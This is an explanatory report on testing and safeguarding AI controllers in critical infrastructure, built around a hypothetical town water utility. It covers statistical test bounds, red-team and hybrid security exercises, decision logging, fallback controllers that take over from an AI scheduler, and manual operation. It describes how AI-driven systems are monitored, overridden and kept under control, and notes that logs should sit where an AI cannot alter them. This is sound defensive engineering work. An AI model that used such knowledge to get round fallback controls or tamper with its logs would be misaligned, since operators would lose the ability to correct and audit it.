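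A digital twin is a simulator that receives measurements from one plant and keeps adjusting to match it. Suppose Hillmere's twin predicts that an hour of pumping will raise the tank by 20 cm, but the real tank rises only 14 cm. The pump may be worn or a pipe may be leaking, so the engineers know to check. Like the detectors that relearned "normal" every hour, a twin that adjusts too readily may adjust to match the fault and stop reporting a difference.

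A physical testbed, which is real equipment in a laboratory, can reveal faults that are missing from manuals and simulators. Erdman, Rowland and colleagues (2023) report in *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise* that the testbed for their exercise exposed a previously undisclosed weakness in a piece of security equipment.

Owners rarely test live plants hard, because a test severe enough to reveal a dangerous failure may cause it. Hillmere could drain the hilltop tank to see whether anyone responds to the alarm, but firefighters might then lack water if a house caught fire. Work-safety rules limited how realistic the physical attack could be even at the mock nuclear site that Erdman and colleagues used. The best time for Hillmere to test hard is before anyone moves into the new homes, but those tests can't show whether the forecasting model predicts water use correctly, because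 there are no customers yet.

### What 300 clean nights prove

Suppose the engineers simulate 300 nights and the scheduler leaves enough water every time. If it fails on a fraction p of nights, and the nights are independent:

chance of n clean nights = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives, for a large number of nights:

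upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

The bound for 300 nights is 1%. A scheduler that fails three or four times a year would pass the test about one time in 20. Hillmere would need about 11,000 clean nights, or 30 years' worth, to support a claim of less than one bad night in ten years. A simulator could produce those over a weekend, but the bound would then apply only to simulated nights.

Testing alone can't support much stronger claims. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation's limit of one failure per billion operating hours for its most critical functions. By the same rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, proposes combining test results with evidence about how the developers built and checked the system. This is reasonable,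 but the result then depends partly on how much an assessor trusts the developers.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. At Hillmere's old tank, 300 nights with a good water level would have been no evidence about chlorine, because nobody measured chlorine where the water left the tank. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 nights followed a repair, the bound for nights after repairs is about 10%.

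A test result is also weaker evidence when it was used to choose the system. If Hillmere tries 20 versions of the scheduler and buys one with a clean record, that version may just have been lucky. *ShiftGuard* (2026) accounts for this problem when selecting rules for when an image classifier should give an answer. For one rule chosen in advance, 59 examples without an error would support a claim that it is wrong less than 5% of the time. *ShiftGuard* accounts for 315 candidate tests, which raises the number of error-free examples needed to 171.

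The trials also have to be independent. Testing on 300 nights from the same dry April is close to testing on one night 300 times. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", since software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. Their method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

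### When conditions change, or somebody chooses them

The bound covers only nights like those tested. In the self-driving study, the failure rate can change when the car's learned software changes or the car moves to different roads. Hillmere faces both kinds of change. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the town can't collect more than about 90 real nights on one version, so the bound never drops below about 3%.

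*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a mathematical case in which an arbitrarily small shift in conditions takes a model from no errors to nothing but errors. Most models probably degrade more gradually, but a clean record can't rule out this worst case. An outage detector in the *AdaptoNet* experiment came fairly close to it when its performance collapsed after it lost the readings around the broken line.

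An attacker creates a different problem, because the attacker doesn't pick conditions at random. Suppose the scheduler fails on one in every 10,000 combinations of readings. The chance that 300 random tests all miss that combination is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^300 ≈ 97%

If one random combination came up each night, Hillmere could expect a failure about once in 27 years. However, an attacker who knows the combination that causes the failure and can falsify the readings could cause it on any night, so random tests can't put a limit on the risk of an attack, no matter how many are run.

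Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems with statistical tests. Their method treats failures as natural and random, as aviation does, and they are clear that they make no claim about hostile attacks. This limit is sensible as long as vendors don't present the certificate as evidence of security.

### Attackers with permission

A red team attacks an organisation with its owner's permission. Its members deliberately search for the combination of conditions that causes a failure, so they can find in a week what random tests would miss for years.

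In August 2026 CISA published the results of two such tests it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a government services organisation never noticed the intrusion. Its security staff faced thousands of routine alerts, worked in disconnected groups and weren't sure who had authority to act. Staff at the other organisation, a water utility, noticed almost immediately, isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and later blocked an attempt to reach the control network.

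After the utility caught them, the testers continued from an assumed breach, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. Idaho National Laboratory also starts its analyses from an assumed breach. The testers gained full control of the office network at both organisations. At the utility, they found passwords stored in plain text, accounts without a second login check, and a way into every employee's cloud email. If the test had ended when the utility caught them, its managers might have learned only that their defences were good.

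WaterISAC credits the utility's speed to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had permission to act, rather than to a bigger budget. This is plausible, but two organisations can differ in many other ways. A red team can confirm that a weakness exists, but finding none doesn't show that a system is secure, because the team may have run out of time or the owner may have put the relevant systems off limits.

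### Guards and network staff in one exercise

Tests for hybrid attacks need to include both the people who guard a site and those who watch its network. Erdman and colleagues believe their May 2023 test was the first to build a digital attack fully into a live exercise with attackers and guards. Sandia hosted it at a mock nuclear site in New Mexico. Forty-nine people from Sandia had a role, and more than 45 people from foreign partners took part or watched. The players were physical and cyber security staff from Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear operator, and they didn't know the scenario in advance. Software displayed the alerts and records that a real attack would have produced on their screens.

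The physical security staff declared an incident about 75 minutes before the cyber security staff did.

| | Physical security staff | Cyber security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Their words for the problem | "Potential unauthorized access to the protected area" | "Unusual account login" |
| Staffing | Round the clock, with an extra shift to call on | Weekday office hours, with little or no reserve |
| Approach to uncertainty | Trained to assume the threat is real and act cautiously | Wanted more certainty, partly because declaring an earlier incident had affected staff and managers |

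The cyber staff had copied their phrase from the alert on their screens. The alert described what had happened on a computer but not what that could mean for the site, and they had probably seen many harmless ones like it. At Hillmere, an alert that reads "someone may have changed who can open the pumping station" would get a faster response than one about a login, but only someone who understands both the network and the doors could write it.

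Erdman and colleagues attribute much of the delay to security culture, but the two groups also paid attention to different messages, so culture may not explain all of it. A faster response isn't always better. The exercise didn't test false alarms, and a site can keep up extra patrols for an afternoon much more easily than for the months a digital intrusion may last.

The organisers call their results "anecdotal", since they ran only one scenario. They compressed it into a few hours, and the attackers followed a fixed script whatever the players did. An actor who already knew the right decisions played the engineer who passed information between the two groups. In a real incident, that engineer might have been as confused as everyone else. Still, the guards stopped the intruders, and information from the cyber staff helped them compensate for security equipment they could no longer trust.

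The small-reactor tabletop exercise from Sandia National Laboratories and Idaho National Laboratory used discussion in place of live players. The attackers, defenders and referees were each a team of one cyber expert and one physical security expert. Attackers and defenders planned in separate rooms for about an hour while the referees moved between them and ruled out unrealistic ideas. The two sides then took turns making moves, each alone with the referees, so neither could react to something it shouldn't have known. Afterwards all three teams discussed what each side would change.

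They played one scenario twice, the second time with staff monitoring the security network. The monitors noticed unusual activity and told the security shift supervisor, who put the site on heightened alert. The defenders then stopped the attack earlier and lost nobody. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the attack followed the same plan both times. The two experts on the defending team also sat together, so they could pass on a warning immediately. In the Canada–US exercise, the cyber staff took more than an hour longer than the guards to decide that there was an incident. A warning helps only if the monitors are willing to give it early, and a tabletop exercise is a poor test of that. Erdman and colleagues similarly note that tabletops leave out the technology and so can't show how quickly or reliably people would perform.

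Sandia's exercise covered four scenarios at one imaginary site, and its report describes the evaluation as "not conclusive". A later series covered three reactor designs. The experts considered the effects of a digital attack but not its likelihood, because nobody could quantify it. One design withstood every combination of effects tested. Another survived each loss on its own but not two of the three possible pairs of losses. The third had a weakness in its physical security that sometimes let attackers win without any digital help.

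Larger exercises test whether organisations can work together. More than 250 organisations took part in the North American grid exercise GridEx in 2023, and SecurityWeek reports an increase of nearly 50% for the next one, in November 2025. NERC's recommendations afterwards, reproduced in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, were largely about communication. They included keeping grid coordinators in touch with the industry's leadership council during a large emergency, and giving military bases and their suppliers a shared understanding of what the bases need. HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide* reports that organisers of a 2025 Los Angeles exercise on a spreading cyber disruption added a practical drill to check whether different agencies' radios would still work together, which a discussion could easily have taken for granted.

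### Accidents and near misses

Investigators turn an unexpected failure into a known failure mode by working out what happened and telling everyone who has the same equipment. After 40 people fell ill in Hillmere, they would put the tank levels, the chlorine readings and the cannery's closing date on one timeline. They would ask why nothing had stopped the problem, then check their explanation by simulating the events of August. Every town that uses the scheduler could then add "water stays too long in the tank" to its hazard analysis.

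Engineers can learn the same lessons from near misses, in which something goes wrong but causes no harm, as from accidents, and near misses happen more often. In the fault tree for Hillmere's hilltop tank, a supply problem occurs 0.5 times a year, and staff or alarms fail to correct it 4% of the time. Over 50 years, the town should expect one dry tank and 24 near misses. Recording near misses would also help the engineers correct their estimates. They assumed that the forecast would be far too low 0.3 times a year. If staff record six such forecasts in the first two years, the engineers can raise that figure long before the tank runs dry.

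This works only if people report near misses and others hear about them. NERC publishes lessons from grid incidents for the whole industry. Its *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two in June, one on a control system's switch to its backup and one on a loss of telecommunications traced to poor oversight of a contractor. The cyber staff's hesitation in the Canada–US exercise shows how an organisation can lose such reports. If people get into trouble for declaring an incident, others will wait for more proof before they declare one.

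Secrecy is sometimes justified. A utility that describes an unrepaired weakness may help attackers exploit it elsewhere, and one facing a lawsuit has reason to say little. But secrecy leaves other sites exposed. Poland's authorities disclosed the attack on the smaller heating plant about eight months after it happened, and until then other plants could not learn from it that a shutdown during maintenance can be deliberate. CISA's red-team advisory is a good compromise because it names neither organisation but describes what each did well and badly, down to the minute.

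AI adds the problem of missing records. Suppose the hilltop tank runs dry in October. Investigators have the water levels and the pump commands, but nobody stored the forecasts, and the vendor replaced the model in September. They can't tell whether the forecast was wrong, the scheduler misused a good forecast, or somebody falsified the model's input data, and each of these would need a different repair.

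A useful log would include the time, the inputs, the model's version, its output and what the equipment or operator then did. For a language model, the log also needs the full text the model received, though investigators may still get a different answer when they rerun the model on that text. Even a complete log will show what a model did more clearly than why it did it. Hillmere's scheduler makes 96 decisions a day, about 35,000 a year, so storage would cost very little. The town should keep the log where neither an intruder nor the AI can change it.

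### Have these methods predicted later incidents?

Systematic comparisons between exercise findings and later incidents are hard to find, and it is easy to read too much into a single case. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the GridEx scenario of November 2025 included drones and military threats. Less than four months later, Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf. The resemblance is weak evidence that exercises can predict attacks, because armies had been using drones against infrastructure for years, the exercise was about the North American grid rather than cloud computing in the Emirates, and a scenario with enough threats in it will resemble some later event.

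The organisers of the Canada–US exercise predicted that the cyber staff wouldn't declare an incident until somebody explained what the unusual login could affect, and they were right. However, the organisers also controlled when that explanation arrived.

Laboratory demonstrations have a mixed record. The 2019 experiment with altered lung scans revealed a technically possible failure, but the attackers who have since reached hospital imaging systems have mostly used simpler methods. Engineers drew the wrong conclusions from the pressure tests on a new 737 fuselage about how an older plane would hold up in salty air.

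A fair score would count both anticipated and unanticipated incidents, and allow for repairs. If an exercise shows that Hillmere's staff ignore login alerts, and the town fixes this, the break-in may never happen. The finding then looks like a false alarm even though it was useful.

Investigations of real incidents are more likely to predict future failures, because they start with one that has already happened. NERC's review of the July 2024 data-centre disconnection described how it happened. Similar disconnections followed in February 2025 and July 2026, before the binding standards meant to prevent them had been written.

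## Limiting the harm from failures nobody foresaw

Analysts, testers and investigators can add failure modes to a list, but nobody can show that the list is complete. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2024) accepts that preventing every risk is unfeasible. It calls for systems that keep their most important functions going during a successful attack, even at reduced quality, which engineers call graceful degradation. It adds that researchers have worked much more on detecting intrusions than on responding to them, and that every detector misses some attacks. A safeguard that starts only when a detector raises an alarm will not start during the attacks that the detector misses.

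Engineers can limit the harm from unforeseen failures by designing against the harm itself rather than its possible causes. Hillmere's hilltop tank could run dry for many reasons, but in every case the water level drops first.

### Protection that needs no diagnosis

The simplest protection is a physical limit. Hillmere's two new pumps can together deliver 80 cubic metres an hour. If the builders fit an open pipe just below the tank's rim, wide enough to carry that flow to a drain, the pumps can't overfill the tank, whatever commands their controller sends. The pipe has no sensor, power supply or software. Leaves or a saboteur could block it, so someone has to check it now and then.

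The float switch near the rim is an independent safety system. It cuts the pumps' power at a fixed level, whether the cause is a bad forecast or an intruder. But it is independent only if it is also physically separate from the other systems. At Hillmere, the cables for the level sensor and the low-level alarm run through one cabinet, so the switch's cable should take another route.

Diverse sensors protect against a wrong reading. Suppose the tank has a float, a pressure gauge at the base and an ultrasonic sensor in the roof, and the controller uses the middle of the three readings. If they show 298, 300 and 480 cubic metres, it uses 300. One sensor that sticks, drifts or is tampered with can't push the result outside the range of the other two. Three identical floats would give much weaker protection, because the same ice or the same manufacturing flaw could jam them all.

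Isolation from outside networks similarly stops a remote intruder whether or not anyone knows which weakness the intruder would have used, but it doesn't stop someone at the site from tampering with the equipment by hand.

### A simple controller that takes over

A learned controller can be useful even if nobody can predict everything it will do, provided that a simpler controller takes over before the learned one causes harm. Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture, or run-time assurance. It consists of the learned controller, a simpler one that engineers can check completely, and a rule for switching between them.

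At the hilltop station, the AI scheduler normally decides when to pump. The tank holds 500 cubic metres and must never drop below the fire reserve of 100. If the simple controller waited until the level reached 100, it would be too late, because the homes keep using water while the pumps start. The engineers therefore work out the worst case they want to survive:

- Sensors may read 5 cubic metres too high.
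- On the hottest evening, the homes use 60 cubic metres an hour for three hours.
- The pumps may take 15 minutes to deliver water.
- One pump may be broken, which leaves 40 cubic metres an hour.

takeover level = reserve + sensor error + use during start-up + shortfall with one pump

= 100 + 5 + (60 × 0.25) + (60 − 40) × 3 = 180 cubic metres

Together, the two pumps could add 20 cubic metres in the 15 minutes it might take to stop them, so the upper limit is 500 − 5 − 20 = 475 cubic metres. Between 180 and 475, the scheduler's commands reach the pumps. Below 180, the simple controller runs every working pump until the tank holds 300, and above 475 it stops them. Once the simple controller has taken over, it keeps control until an operator resets it.

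The repair-week failure shows what this adds. The forecasting model had learned from days when a half-closed main restricted the homes' water use, so the scheduler filled the tank to only 325 for a day that needed 350. If the homes use water evenly from 6 am to 11 pm, and the pumps start promptly, the day goes roughly like this:

| Time on Friday | Scheduler alone | With the simple controller |
|---|---|---|
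| 1 pm | 180 cubic metres and falling | 180; both pumps start |
| 5 pm | Just below the fire reserve | 260 |
| 7:20 pm | 50; the low-level alarm sounds | 210 |
| 9:50 pm | Empty | 230, with the pumps running again |

The simple controller works without information about the repair crew, the forecast or the training data. When it takes over, Hillmere pays for a few hours of expensive daytime power but gets an early sign that something is wrong with the scheduler. Staff should investigate each takeover as a near miss, because the backup could otherwise hide a faulty scheduler for years.

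The margin also reduces the room for storing cheap water on ordinary days. The tank has 400 cubic metres of room above the fire reserve, and the two limits leave the scheduler 295, about a quarter less.

The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. The tank can still empty if the main bursts or a storm cuts the station's power. The rule doesn't cover chlorine, so water can go stale even when the tank level is safe. The simple controller must be in its own device, between the scheduler and the pumps, where nobody can change it over the network. In the original design, one PLC runs both pumps, so an intruder who altered it could also have disabled a backup program inside it.

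An attacker might also trigger the takeover deliberately. At Hillmere that would only raise the electricity bill, because pumping water into a low tank is harmless. Many plants have no harmless fallback. Their engineers should look for a fallback that keeps the service running slowly before they settle for a shutdown.

### Failsafes and incident plans

CISA and its partners recommend much of this in their voluntary 2025 guidance. They ask operators to set thresholds for returning a plant to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. Where an AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person must step in.

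They give no numbers, which is reasonable for advice that covers dams, refineries and traffic lights. But working out the numbers takes most of the effort. Hillmere could set its limit at 180 only because the engineers knew how long the pumps take to start and how much water people use on a hot evening.

The agencies also want operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to write into their safety procedures and incident plans how staff would bypass or replace the AI. For the hilltop station, a useful plan would settle these points in advance:

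1. Who may switch the scheduler off at 3 am without asking a manager.
2. How they do it if the network is what they no longer trust. A labelled switch at the station would work.
3. What else stops working, such as a leak detector that uses the scheduler's forecasts.
4. Which records staff copy before anyone restarts or replaces the model.
5. Who decides that the scheduler can come back, and on what evidence.

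Incident plans often omit the last point, even though a scheduler that looks normal after a restart may still have the same flaw or the same intruder.

### Can the staff run it by hand?

Manual operation is the fallback when automatic fallbacks also fail. In November 2026, an industry coalition urged US policymakers to put resilience first, citing a finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The figure comes from the SANS Institute's annual survey of industrial security, published a week earlier.

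SANS asked 696 people whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, 40% didn't know and the remaining 11% gave other answers. Most of the 85% who didn't report full capability were therefore partially capable or unsure, so they can't all be counted as incapable. Excluding those who didn't know, a quarter said they were fully capable.

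The 40% may partly reflect who answered. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, describes them as IT and security professionals. A network specialist might not know what operators can run by hand, though anyone planning for a cyberattack ought to have asked them. In 2023, SANS found that 56% had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. That question didn't specify 48 hours and included reduced operation, so the two figures don't show a decline.

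Senior managers were far more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office systems were fully compromised. Of these, 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% for a time on manual controls. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many leaders replied. Losing the office network is also a milder problem than losing central control. But the leaders' own exercises give little basis for confidence in manual operation, because they required IT security staff in 83% of their discussion exercises and plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%.

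A staffing calculation for Hillmere shows why "partially capable" is such a common answer. The town has three trained operators. Covering one site by hand for 48 hours takes six eight-hour shifts, or two each, which is tiring but possible. Covering both the old tank and the hilltop station takes 12 shifts, so each operator would work 32 of the 48 hours. Hillmere can run either site by hand for a weekend, but not both. Running one site for a week would take seven shifts each. If an operator is sick, the others must cover more shifts. Hinton reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

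Regular practice preserves the manual skills that automation erodes. If each of the three operators runs the station by hand for one eight-hour shift every quarter, the drills take 96 hours a year and cost about $3,800 at $40 an hour. Pumping will be less efficient on those days, and an operator could make a mistake on the live system, so the simple controller should stay on during the drill. Drills would cost a refinery far more, because its processes are faster and a mistake could spoil a batch or cause a fire.

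SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant. Only 29% of respondents test that often. Another 16% have never formally tested, the same share as in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025). Among organisations that test yearly and include control systems in their continuity plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are predictions, and Hinton cites research by the data company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

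### Can a supervisor notice in time?

CISA and its partners write that, ultimately, "humans are responsible for functional safety", but being responsible doesn't give people the time or information they need to act. Suppose a Hillmere operator must approve each of the scheduler's 96 daily decisions, and one in 1,000 is wrong. A wrong one arrives about every ten days, after roughly a thousand good ones. The operator also sees the same forecast and level as the scheduler, so the wrong decision looks like all the others, and requiring approval adds very little safety.

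The operator does much better with a normal day's level to compare against. On a normal day the tank starts at 450 cubic metres and holds about 325 at noon, but on the Friday after the repair it would hold about 200 by then. A screen that shows both numbers makes the problem obvious five hours before the level reaches the fire reserve, even to someone who glances at it once an hour.

A human supervisor is a safeguard for a slow process if the display includes evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Failures that develop in seconds, such as a voltage collapse on a grid, still require an automatic limit. The supervisor sets that limit beforehand and investigates afterwards.

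### Two European laws for one attack

Organisations tend to make one department responsible for locks and guards and another for networks. European Union law is divided in a similar way between two directives, which were adopted on the same day in December 2022. Each member country has to write both into national law.

| | NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) | CER (Directive 2022/2557) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Security of network and information systems | Keeping essential services going through any other disruption, including accidents, natural disasters, sabotage and terrorism |
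| Who has duties | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Organisations that a government names as critical, whatever their size |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |

The NIS2 and CER directives both cover energy, drinking water and health. A body that a government names as critical under CER automatically falls under the stricter tier of NIS2, even if it is small. NIS2 also covers the physical surroundings of computer systems, and CER leaves to NIS2 most duties for data centres and other digital infrastructure. The national authorities for the two laws must share information.

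The division still complicates reporting a hybrid attack. If someone cuts a hospital's power while an accomplice locks its computers, the hospital may have to report one event under two laws, possibly to two authorities. Each could learn about only half of the attack. Neither directive sets a minimum time that a service must be able to run manually. Both require planning for continuity and recovery but let operators and national authorities decide what is enough.

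The bigger weakness so far is delay. Countries had until 17 October 2024 to adopt both laws. That November the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 countries over NIS2 and 24 over CER, and in May 2025 it sent a further formal warning to 19 over NIS2. Germany's NIS2 law took effect only in December 2025, and a month later the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the directive. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name their critical entities under CER. The main duties start ten months after a government notifies an entity, so for many organisations they won't apply until 2027.

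Christopher's 2025 survey found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones, but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. This suggests that regulation may help plants cope with attacks it doesn't prevent. But the survey covered very few serious incidents. Of 330 respondents, 22% had an incident, and 8% of those incidents, or about six, involved a risk to safety or reliability. Regulated companies may also be larger and richer, which could explain some of the difference.

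### Does backup equipment make things worse?

Extra safeguards add parts, and parts break. Perrow's objection to safety equipment applies to everything Hillmere has just installed. If each level sensor fails once in ten years, three of them need three times as many repairs as one. The return is large, however. A single sensor gives a wrong level once in ten years. With three, two have to fail before anyone repairs the first. If a repair takes a week and the failures are independent:

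3 × 0.1 × (2 × 0.1 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.001 times a year

That is less than once in 800 years. The real rate is higher, because lightning or an intruder could disable two together, but it would have to be far higher to cancel the gain.

The objection is much stronger when the backup is as complicated as the system it protects. A second AI that supervises the first could miss the same problems, and engineers would then have two systems they can't check. Hillmere's simple controller avoids this because it has only a few rules and an unnecessary takeover does no harm. A switch that could wrongly shut down a hospital's ventilation would need much closer scrutiny.

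### Isolation without going blind

Another objection is that a plant cut off from outside networks also loses the people and programs that watch it for trouble. The one-way data link that CISA and its partners prefer partly solves this. An outside detector can still monitor the plant and alert the control room by phone, but neither it nor anyone who breaks into it can send commands to the pumps. Hillmere would still lose remote repairs and automatic updates, and an outside AI could advise the operators but not control the plant.

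In practice many plants have neither isolation nor monitoring. Only 13% of OT network segments are fully isolated, according to an analysis by the security company Forescout (Kovacs, 2026). SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says that fewer than 10% of OT networks have network monitoring, a figure that comes from Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Dragos also reports that 30% of its 2025 investigations began with a suspicion that something was wrong, and that in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Such plants do not yet face the supposed choice between isolation and monitoring, and a one-way link would improve both.

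John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told The IT Nerd that certain decades-old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems, and that official advice often ignores this. That is a fair objection to full isolation, but partial separation can also help. SANS says of the Dragos findings that in well-structured networks the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". SANS sells training in this subject, so it has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because each additional barrier gives an intruder another chance to make a mistake.

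### What a small utility can afford

In Christopher's survey, 60% of respondents said that a lack of time, budget or staff had kept them from fully securing remote access. Muncaster reports that a third of organisations in the 2026 survey were using AI or automation to make up for staff shortages. That is understandable, but a utility that replaces one of its three operators with an automated scheduler may come to depend on the scheduler, with fewer people left who can run the pumps without it.

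The cheapest protections, such as an overflow pipe, a float switch and a written rule about the overnight level, don't involve software, and they work against failures that an expensive detector would miss. The more expensive protections should be counted as part of the cost of the AI. If the extra sensors and the simple controller cost $30,000 and last ten years, the fallback comes to about $6,800 a year, including practice shifts. The scheduler is still worth having if it saves Hillmere $12,000 a year in electricity, but if it saves only $5,000, the town would do better to keep its old timetable. CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established method would do the job before they buy AI.

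This doesn't help a utility that can't afford basic repairs to its existing equipment. The industry coalition asks for more public funding for such operators, which would benefit its members because they sell security products. The coalition is probably still right, because a town of 3,000 people has to run a water supply even if it chooses not to buy a scheduler.
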